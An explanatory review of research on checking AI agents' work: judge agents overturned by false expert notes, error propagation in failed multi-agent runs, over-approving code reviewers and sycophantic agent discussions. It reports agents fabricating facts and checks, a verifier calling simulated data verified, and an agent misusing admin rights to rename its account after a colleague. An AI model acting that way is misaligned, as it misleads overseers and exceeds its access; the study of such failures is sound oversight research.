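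Rajasekaran reports no figures for this effect, but Anthropic later published some for a product built on the same idea. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, lists "outcomes" as one of two Anthropic features in which a model checks the work from a separate context. The user describes what success looks like, and a grader that can't see the worker's reasoning compares the output with that description. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the 10-point gain is the best case.

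Newer models have not made checking unnecessary on harder projects. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on extending web applications through ten successive requests each. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.694 out of 1. Making new features work with earlier ones was consistently harder than building the new features.

### The music program

Rajasekaran tested the simplified system by asking it for a full music production program that runs in a browser. The run took three hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

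| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. Acting on the rejections cost far more, with $42.77 going to the second and third builds. Evaluation and rebuilding together made up 43% of the total.

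Both evaluations found faults that an evaluator judging by appearances would have missed. The first praised the design but rejected the program because several central features were only for show. Users couldn't drag a piece of recorded sound along the timeline, for example, and there were no controls for the instruments. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users couldn't split or resize a piece of sound.

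Rajasekaran could make a short piece of music with the final version, but describes the app as far from a professional program. Its built-in assistant composed poorly, and the evaluator was little help with that because Claude can't hear. The evaluator could confirm that a control worked, but couldn't tell whether the music was any good.

### The missing error rate

This evidence is one developer's account of a few runs, and it contains no false acceptance rate. The evaluator's own scores can't replace one because, according to Prabaker, they help to track progress within a project but are not very comparable between products or runs. Wilson says the full system mainly suits new projects, unless developers customise and test it extensively for an existing one.

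Similar judges have done well on narrower jobs. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a testing agent for generated web applications that made five errors. All five were false alarms, so it never passed a broken application.

Nukrai and colleagues compared their browser-operating judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with engineers' verdicts on 300 tests. The judge fully passed seven (11%) of the 62 tests that the engineers failed, and gave half marks to another seven. It failed four (2%) of the 212 tests that the engineers passed. The judge was significantly more lenient than the engineers only on tests of whether a new feature worked with an earlier one.

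That 11% is probably lower than the rate for an evaluator like Rajasekaran's. The EvoWeb judge received a short test with a stated expected result, while Rajasekaran's evaluator had to decide for itself how far to explore. The engineers also based most of their verdicts on the judge's screenshots and recorded actions. In the 39 cases where this evidence was not enough, they opened the application themselves and agreed with the judge only 38.5% of the time. Disagreement was likely in these cases because they were the most ambiguous, but they were also the only ones in which the engineers looked beyond what the judge had seen.

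## A false expert note that overturns correct verdicts

Anthropic's early evaluator sometimes found a real fault, then dismissed it and approved the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced similar reversals by giving judge agents a note claiming that an expert had already assessed the work. They counted how often the judges gave up a correct verdict to agree with the note.

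Judges in real use often receive notes like this, such as a screening result from a cheaper model or a comment from a colleague. These notes are usually meant to help the judge, but some are wrong.

### How the experiment worked

The judges were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each assessed about 980 pieces of work. About half came from the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the rest came from the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and AJ-Bench's file, Postgres and web research tasks. The judges could use tools and see the full trajectory. The datasets' own fixed checks served as the ground truth.

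A judge first assessed each piece of work three times without a note, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then assessed the work three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note said that a domain expert had "determined with confidence" that the agent left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the note said that the expert had found all the requirements met.

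Each verdict is either pass or fail, so a note that contradicts a verdict is false if the verdict was correct and true if it was wrong. The *harmful flip rate* is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong when the note was added. The *helpful flip rate* is the share of its wrong verdicts that became correct. The table gives both rates for all five datasets combined, calculated from the published counts.

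| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues report that the false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. That matches the average for Opus when each dataset counts equally, and the same average across all four judges is 31%. Rates for single datasets range from 3% for Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified to 77% for Qwen3 on the Postgres tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts, 36 of which were overturned.

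Opus was the most accurate judge without notes, but if it received only the false notes, its accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four judges. Sonnet's would fall only to 67%. A test without notes, such as DevAI or AJ-Bench, would therefore favour the judge whose accuracy falls most when it receives false notes.

Sonnet had produced the work it judged in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so a preference for its own output may partly explain why it kept its passing verdicts there. But it also had lower harmful flip rates than Opus on all three AJ-Bench sets, where various models had done the work.

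Each judge changed its verdict more often after a true note than after a false one, so the judges did not follow the notes blindly. Either the evidence still had some influence, or the judges were less confident in the verdicts they had got wrong.

The expert note was deliberately blunt, and real comments often aren't. When the note instead began "I only skimmed this quickly" and just suggested a verdict, the judges still overturned 11% of their correct verdicts on average. Some of these reversals could be ordinary variation, since a judge can reach different verdicts on the same work without a note. Taking the majority of three runs reduces that variation but doesn't remove it, and the comparison has no second set of runs without a note to measure how much remains.

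People are susceptible too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after coming to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

### Why the judges changed their verdicts

A judge might follow a false note because it stops looking too soon, makes up a reason to agree, or gives the expert's claim more weight than the evidence it has seen. To tell these apart, Brown and colleagues took each run in which the note overturned a correct verdict and had three models compare it with the same judge's run without the note, then vote on an explanation.

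In *over-trust*, the judge investigates about as well as it does without the note and reaches the right conclusion, but then reverses its verdict. One case is almost identical to the earlier customer migration example. A worker had to add 200 customers to a database. The judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and required values, and compared individual records with the source data. Without the note, it passed the work with 99% confidence. When given the note, it ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then added "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the work.

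A judge that trusts the note too much can also read the same facts more strictly. One worker's answer to a question about films named the Wikipedia page it relied on and gave a footnote number, but no link. The judge accepted this in all three runs without the note, but failed the answer in all three runs with it, mainly because the link was missing.

*Invented evidence*, which Brown and colleagues call hallucination, means that the judge makes up a fact or a requirement. In one case, a worker had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, then noticed the word "backup" in the main folder's name. It decided that the real test would probably look at a different folder and failed the work, even though it had just established that this was the folder being evaluated. In another case, the task asked for three distinct, non-empty text-editing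 macros, and the judge deducted points because two were trivial, although the task allowed trivial macros.

In *under-investigation*, the judge skips a decisive check. In one case, a worker was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead created and analysed its own tables, which held 12 made-up rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the substitution and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming that the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and gave the work 95. It noticed that the data looked like a sample but called this a minor concern.

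Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly across the three explanations. In most of these flips, the Claude judges had the evidence they needed and decided against it, so laziness was not their main fault. Brown and colleagues note that more capable models may tend to do this, but four judges from three model families are too few to tell.

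Models produced these shares by classifying other models' reasoning, and the shares cover scores for qualities such as completeness as well as pass-or-fail verdicts. On pass-or-fail verdicts alone, the models attributed only 46% of flips to over-trust. But three people also labelled 97 such flips without seeing the models' labels, and the majority labels attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to invented evidence. The models had found invented evidence in 26 of the 97, about three times as many as the people did. So over-trust seems to be the most common fault, although both the people and the models relied on what the judge wrote, which may not be the real reason for its verdict.

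### Longer investigations

If the notes worked mainly by making judges careless, judges should have flipped less often when they took more turns. The open-weight judges did, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen3, but the Claude judges flipped more often with more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet.

Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not solve the problem. But the correlations are weak, and the judges chose their own number of turns. They may have taken more turns on work that was hard to assess, and a note may also change the verdict more easily on such work. An experiment that assigned judges different numbers of turns could separate the effect of taking more turns from the effect of difficulty.

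### The wording of the note

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed work and a list of seven or nine error types, and asked it which types were present. They then added a note about those errors and measured how many of the remaining types Sonnet also marked as present.

Sonnet added 65% of the remaining types when the note asserted that the work contained the errors, but only 22% when the note described the errors as flagged and in need of verification. In a separate comparison of sources, a claim from a domain expert had the largest effect (80%) and a claim from an earlier language-model judge had the smallest (38%). Replacing "definitely" with "possibly" cut the effect from 62% to 22%. Moving the same note from the judge's instructions to a message from the worker at the end of the trajectory reduced the effect from 77% to 43%.

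These labels had no ground truth, so some of the additions may have been correct. Still, a developer who has to pass along a reviewer's comment can probably reduce its influence by presenting it as something to check.

### Notes alleging failure and notes alleging success

The effect of a false note also depended on its direction. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that false notes in each direction overturned, for all four judges combined.

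| Dataset | Note alleging failure | Note alleging success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench, Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench, files | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench, web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, a false note more easily made the judges reject good work than approve bad work. So judges do not always err towards approval the way Anthropic's evaluator did. SWE-bench Verified may be the exception because its trajectories often included passing tests, which make it hard to persuade a judge that the work failed. Brown and colleagues also suspect that the judges had seen some of this widely used benchmark during training.

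Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false reassurance did more damage than false alarms in another kind of code review. They asked models to decide from the text of a C or C++ function whether it had a security flaw, and attached notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances cut detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes raised it because the model examined the line and found the check.

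The two results may differ because one note is easier to check than the other. A judge can disprove an alarm about a particular line by finding the safety check there. A claim that some unnamed requirement is unmet is much harder to disprove, because the judge may have overlooked a requirement no matter how many it confirms.

A false rejection that goes back to a worker agent can waste time and also lead the agent to damage correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents' correct work for later problems, when the agents could not check the accusation themselves. The worst of 14 models damaged the correct work in 60% of runs.

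### Four attempted remedies

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet:

- A one-line guard in the judge's instructions warned that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable, and told the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- An evidence checklist required the judge to work out the acceptance criteria itself, and to pass the work only if it could cite something it had observed for each one.
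- A set of learned guidelines, distilled from the judge's past runs, gave advice such as rerunning tests and not inventing requirements.
- A second pass, without tools, reviewed each failing verdict and overturned it if it cited no specific observed failure.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line guard | 5% | 12% |
| Learned guidelines | 8% | 13% |
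| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The starting rates differ from Sonnet's pooled rates in the main experiment, 11% and 33%, so the changes are more informative than the levels.

The guard worked best and had almost no downside. The checklist may have helped little because the judge usually already had evidence it could cite for either verdict. In the film case, for example, it could point to the missing link. The same kind of detail could let a wrong verdict survive the second pass. That pass also cannot catch false approvals, because it reviews only failing verdicts.

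The guard and the guidelines probably look better here than they would in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would face. The guidelines even include a warning that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence.

Warnings have had mixed results with text-only judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested one with GPT-4.1. When the model classified business messages for compliance, seeing a wrong earlier label flipped 10% of its correct judgments to that label, and a warning to disregard such information reduced this to 4%. But when it scored a summary from 0 to 5, seeing an earlier low score lowered its own score by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it.

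### When ignoring the note is worth it

The guard lowered the rate of helpful flips by 18 percentage points and the rate of harmful flips by 13. It can still prevent more harmful flips than helpful ones, because a judge usually starts with more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

Suppose a judge gets 75 of 100 verdicts right and then receives a note contradicting each one. At Sonnet's rates without the guard, it loses 13.5 correct verdicts and fixes 7.5 wrong ones, which leaves 69 right. With the guard, it loses 3.75 and fixes 3, which leaves about 74, still slightly fewer than the 75 it had right without notes.

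Only a quarter of the notes in this example are true. If *q* is the share of contradicting notes that are true, the notes change accuracy by 0.30*q* − 0.18(1 − *q*) without the guard and by 0.12*q* − 0.05(1 − *q*) with it. Assuming that the flip rates stay the same, the judge does better without the guard when *q* is above about 0.42. Developers would therefore need to know how reliable their reviewers' notes are before telling a judge to ignore them.

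Brown and colleagues argue that judges should be calibrated to credit a note only when their own investigation supports it, rather than be denied context. They found that about a third of the helpful changes of verdict came from better investigation. In one case, a worker claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. With a note alleging failure, it found an archived copy, saw that the film wasn't listed, and correctly failed the answer. In the other helpful changes, the judge either deferred to a note that happened to be true or reinterpreted evidence it already had.

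Some deference to an expert is reasonable. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a judge 75%, and their errors are independent, the expert is three times as likely to be right when they disagree (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75). The judges could not have known that no expert had reviewed the work. But a judge that has counted all 200 customers and checked their records is much more likely to be right than usual, and a note that names no fault gives it little reason to discard that evidence. The best response might be to report the contradiction and ask which requirement was unmet, but the experiment required a pass or a fail.

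Training models to yield only to good reasons is difficult. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without offering evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 percentage points less often, but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. Training the same model on both skills together improved both on three of four datasets, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

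Shah and colleagues saw a similar all-or-nothing response when they warned judges that their record of internet standards was incomplete. Three of the four judges seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two.

Checking the note in a separate step may work better than a warning. In one of Liu and Gao's tests, a separate call to the model compared each of the tool's claims with the code, and the reviewing model then saw which claims the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not change its accuracy with true notes. A second model's gain, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify had at first produced a larger gain, but most of it disappeared on new functions. The separate step also requires a claim specific enough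 to check, and the expert's note in Brown and colleagues' experiment was too vague for that.

A developer can also leave the note out, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for earlier scores that have no bearing on the work. This may not be enough if another agent sees the note while collecting the judge's evidence. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system for detecting illicit cryptocurrency transactions. Hiding a risk score from the judge did not remove the score's influence, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it.

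## Ninety-five failed runs by agent teams: warnings present, nobody acting

Brown and colleagues planted the false claims that misled their judges. In a team of agents, false claims also arise during ordinary work, and each agent relies on what the others report. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. They asked where each error entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

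### Tracing an error to its origin

The researchers, at Villanova University, took 88 of the runs from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. In 29 of these, the team was Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In the other 59, a manager agent assembled a group of experts for each question. The last seven runs came from a collection that includes several programming teams.

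For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure. The annotator recorded the step where that error entered, how later steps reused it, and the step where the failure became visible. The annotator also recorded whether anything before the failure contradicted the error, and whether any agent noticed and responded.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a run from outside their sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the repository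 not copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The run went wrong when the agent decided to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. It then messaged the wrong person, believing it had asked Alex. Two of the results it received contained evidence of the mistake, but it didn't react to either. A time limit would have shortened the 81 turns of waiting, which were a symptom of the mistake, but it wouldn't have found the repository or restored the account's name.

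### Evidence that the agents didn't use

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, failures most often began (42%) when an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool reported success.

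In 68 runs (72%), something before the failure contradicted the error. The table shows what happened to that evidence.

| Evidence against the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |
| No such evidence in the run | 27 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

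An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that had made the error or its orchestrator in 17 runs, from a tool or verifier in nine, and from another agent on the team in only three. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but nobody followed up.

The teams responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. For instance, Magentic-One's orchestrator often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop. Its new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

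It is not very surprising that no response fully worked, because the annotator recorded only errors that contributed to the final failure, which excluded any that the agents had completely repaired. In 11 runs, human labellers had blamed an earlier step than the annotator did, and in most of these the agents had fixed the earlier error before a different one caused the run to fail. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often teams catch their mistakes. Most of these teams did have information that should have made them stop and check, although such evidence is easier to spot for a reader who already knows that the run failed.

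A simple probability model in the paper, using invented probabilities, illustrates why agents in long runs gain so little from noticing errors without removing them. In the model, an error enters a clean run with probability 3% at each step, and a run containing an error fails for good with probability 5% at each step. If the agents never remove errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they remove an existing error with probability 25% at each step, about 60% survive.

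### Controls that might have reached the errors

For each run, the annotator also judged which controls could have observed the error and reached the part of the system it affected. The table lists the five controls that met both conditions in the most runs, and how often each was the most direct remedy.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the worker didn't use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
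| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 runs (67%) | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 runs (43%) | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 runs (40%) | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 runs (38%) | 20 runs |

A judge ranks first because it can read almost anything in the run. But it might not have drawn the right conclusion, since the agents in 60 runs had the evidence too and still failed. Recording sources applies to fewer errors but is most often the direct remedy, mainly for made-up facts. A system that stores only claims with sources can keep out a made-up fact even if nobody notices that it is false. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any of the tasks with these controls, so the percentages are judgments about what might have worked.

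Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. This remedy suits accidents that may not happen again, such as a misread page. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In ten runs, for example, a manager had given its team a garbled description or a different task. The team would have received the same description again, and a judge that relied on it might have approved a good answer to the wrong task.

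In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to shared information that restoring one agent wouldn't correct. Similarly, in the case of the renamed account, returning the agent to an earlier state would make it forget the change without undoing it.

### A model as the annotator

The study's main weakness is that Claude did the annotation. A separate instance read each run in full and followed a written protocol of about four pages. Wang and colleagues didn't have people annotate the same runs, so they can't report how often a person would have agreed with Claude. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two. It may have overlooked evidence, as the agents did, or seen a contradiction where a person would see only an ambiguous remark.

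Two checks didn't depend on Claude's judgment alone. The first compared the origins Claude identified with human labels in Who&When, which Claude hadn't used. These labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude's origin matched the human step in 40 of the 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52. It was earlier in 37 runs, as one would expect from an annotator looking for the first error, and later in 11.

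Agreement within one step was 66% for the manager-led teams and 45% for Magentic-One. The manager-led teams' runs had a median of nine steps, and two steps picked at random from nine are within one step of each other 31% of the time. For Magentic-One's median of 33 steps, the figure is about 9%. Claude did clearly better than random guessing on both, but these comparisons overstate its advantage because errors cluster early in a run.

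For the second check, a program searched all 184 Who&When runs for crashes in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. It found them in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25.

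The first check gives evidence that Claude can locate errors, and the second establishes a separate fact about the collection, but neither tests the figures of 72% and 88%. The crashes weaken the main finding a little, because more than half of the Magentic-One runs in the sample ended with an answer from the software, so their agents lost any remaining chance to act on the evidence.

### Mutual over-approval

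*Mutual over-approval* is the tendency of agents in a team to accept one another's claims as fact. Suppose the agent in the customer migration reports 200 rows moved, and a second agent writes in the project log that the migration is complete. A reviewer compares the log with the report, finds they match, and approves. The manager sees three agents in agreement, but all three rely on one row count, and nobody has looked for the missing customers. The agents may also run on the same model and miss the same errors, but even if they ran on different models, this approval wouldn't show that every customer was moved.

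In 44 of the 95 runs, according to Claude's labels, a verifier approved something wrong. The error was a bad decision in 16 runs, a made-up fact in another 16, a corrupted handover in six, a misread observation in four, and a defective task description in two. An instruction to "check the work" doesn't specify which of these to look for. Comparing an answer with the conversation so far won't expose a made-up fact that all the agents have already accepted.

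The label for these failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed seven multi-agent frameworks with the help of six expert annotators and drew up a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, known as MAST. In the latest version, which covers 1,642 runs, missing or incomplete verification makes up 8.2% of the recorded failures and incorrect verification 9.1%. Wang and colleagues applied each of these two labels to 44 runs, so each makes up roughly 16% of all the labels they assigned. Their sample contains only failed runs, which may explain part of the difference.

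Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks. A team that wrote a chess program, for example, confirmed that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall objective raised one system's success rate by 15.6 percentage points, so such a check can help even when the team already has a reviewer.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs of agents carrying out investigations. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because approving a wrong final answer counts as incorrect verification. The successful runs are more informative, because they show that a team can get the right answer even when its verifier makes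 mistakes, as happened in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successes.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later and more specific taxonomy, covers agents that work for different parties and keep private information. Its list of failures includes "filing on unchecked corroboration" and "detection without consequence". It rates unchecked corroboration as more acute in these teams than in teams with a shared workspace. An agent that can't see how another agent reached a conclusion has little evidence for it beyond that agent's word.

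### How often reviewers approve faulty code

Wang and colleagues couldn't measure a false acceptance rate, because all their runs had failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports one for code review. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code without being told which model had written each one. Hidden tests determined which pieces were correct. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request.

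Seven of the reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. On average, the ten reviewers were right 53% of the time. Approving everything would have been right 50% of the time. No reviewer told the wrong and correct versions apart in more than 19% of the pairs.

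The reviewers could run the code, and in 94–98% of reviews they wrote working tests that exercised it. Counting only those reviews changed no error rate by more than two percentage points. But the mistakes in the code were hard to find, because the agents that wrote it had usually tested it and believed it worked, so many of the obvious ones were already gone. The reviewers would probably do better on a random sample of faulty code.

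Reviewers can do much better with decisive evidence. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six reviewers the official test results for changes that coding agents had made. Across 122 new cases, five of the six made fewer errors of both kinds, and two made no errors. Deployed reviewers don't have those tests. When Guo and colleagues supplied well-structured but unchecked evidence, reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good work.

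A correct rejection also has to reach the agent that can fix the fault. In BOBA's projects of 20 successive requests, agents working alone completed 51% on average. This rose to 59% when they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and were allowed one repair. But the repairs also broke working features, and the share of projects where this happened rose by three to nine percentage points. Naming the failing test once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without details, in the two models tested this way. Naming the test gave the agent a fact that contradicted its belief, and Magentic-One's new plans had contained no such fact.

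### Agreement that spreads

Agents may also agree because a user has expressed an opinion. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, discuss multiple-choice questions over five rounds. In every case, a user claimed that a wrong option was correct. Each model first judged the claim alone, then saw the others' one-word verdicts and could change its own.

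Without further help, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. The researchers then told each model how prone the others were to agreeing with users, on a four-step scale from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". They had measured this beforehand by recording how often each model endorsed a claim it did not endorse when asked neutrally. With these rankings, the final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often, and the smallest Llama model gained 22 points. A conference poster by Kasprova and colleagues reports a gain of 14% on 15 subjects not used in the original test.

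The gain may come partly from the experiment's design. Since the user was always wrong, anything that made the models more suspicious of the user would raise their scores, and a label such as "very sycophantic" might do that by itself. The real rankings did beat random ones, so their content mattered too. But without cases in which the user was right, the experiment can't show how often a suspicious team would reject a true claim. It also measures agreement with the user rather than with other agents.

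*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that debating agents more inclined to agree were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when a disagreement arose. Debates among three agents were more accurate and ended this way less often than debates between two, where a single concession ends the disagreement.

### When disagreement helps

A team benefits from a dissenter only if the dissenter speaks up and the others reconsider. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe this with three quantities:

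- *c* is the probability that an agent whose own answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer instead.
- *a* is the probability that such an agent then adopts the majority's answer as its own.
- *γ* measures how much more often open disagreement moves agents to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Suppose that nearly everybody starts out wrong. In each round, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied by about 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*. The term *ca* represents agents who give in and come to believe what they said, and (1 − *c*)*γ* represents corrections that follow from open dissent. The correct minority grows if the second term is larger, which means that *c* must be below a critical value:

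*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55, so the team can recover even if dissenters stay quiet half the time. If everyone who stays quiet also adopts the majority's answer (*a* = 1), the critical value drops to 0.375. The formula assumes that each agent sees the statements of at least three others.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the idea on nine models, using problems that a team could solve only by combining clues held by different agents. They told some teams to answer honestly and others to value cohesion. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its critical value, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a vote taken beforehand. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks and was unclear on the third.

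They also set the withholding rate directly in four models. Making agents always state the majority's answer removed nearly all the gain. Making them always state their own private answer increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed. A "private answer" is just what the model gives when told that nobody else will see it. Still, the result suggests that telling agents to speak up would have helped most in the 19 runs where an agent had acknowledged the evidence against an error. In the 41 runs where nobody mentioned that evidence, the agents may not have had a dissenting view to express.

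Teams gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off, because reasoning models more readily adopted the majority's answer. Reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold the rest. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

Agents that criticise one another may still reject a correct minority view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that estimate probabilities for forecasting questions. On one question, mutual criticism led the team to drop a correct minority view. On another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

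A team's structure can keep evidence available even when one agent passes on something false. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still succeeded in 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for teams that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy, because the correct information could reach the agents by another route.

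## Whether a second checker makes different mistakes

A second checker helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Estimates of its reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently, meaning that a failure in one would not make a failure in another more likely.

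### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used 27 programs to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other 18. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

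They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

If the programs had failed independently at these failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction (z = 100.51). A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also often failed together.

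Some programmers made the same mistake when deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. The first program would therefore have been useless as a backup for the second against this mistake, even though the mistake made it fail on only about one input in 4,300.

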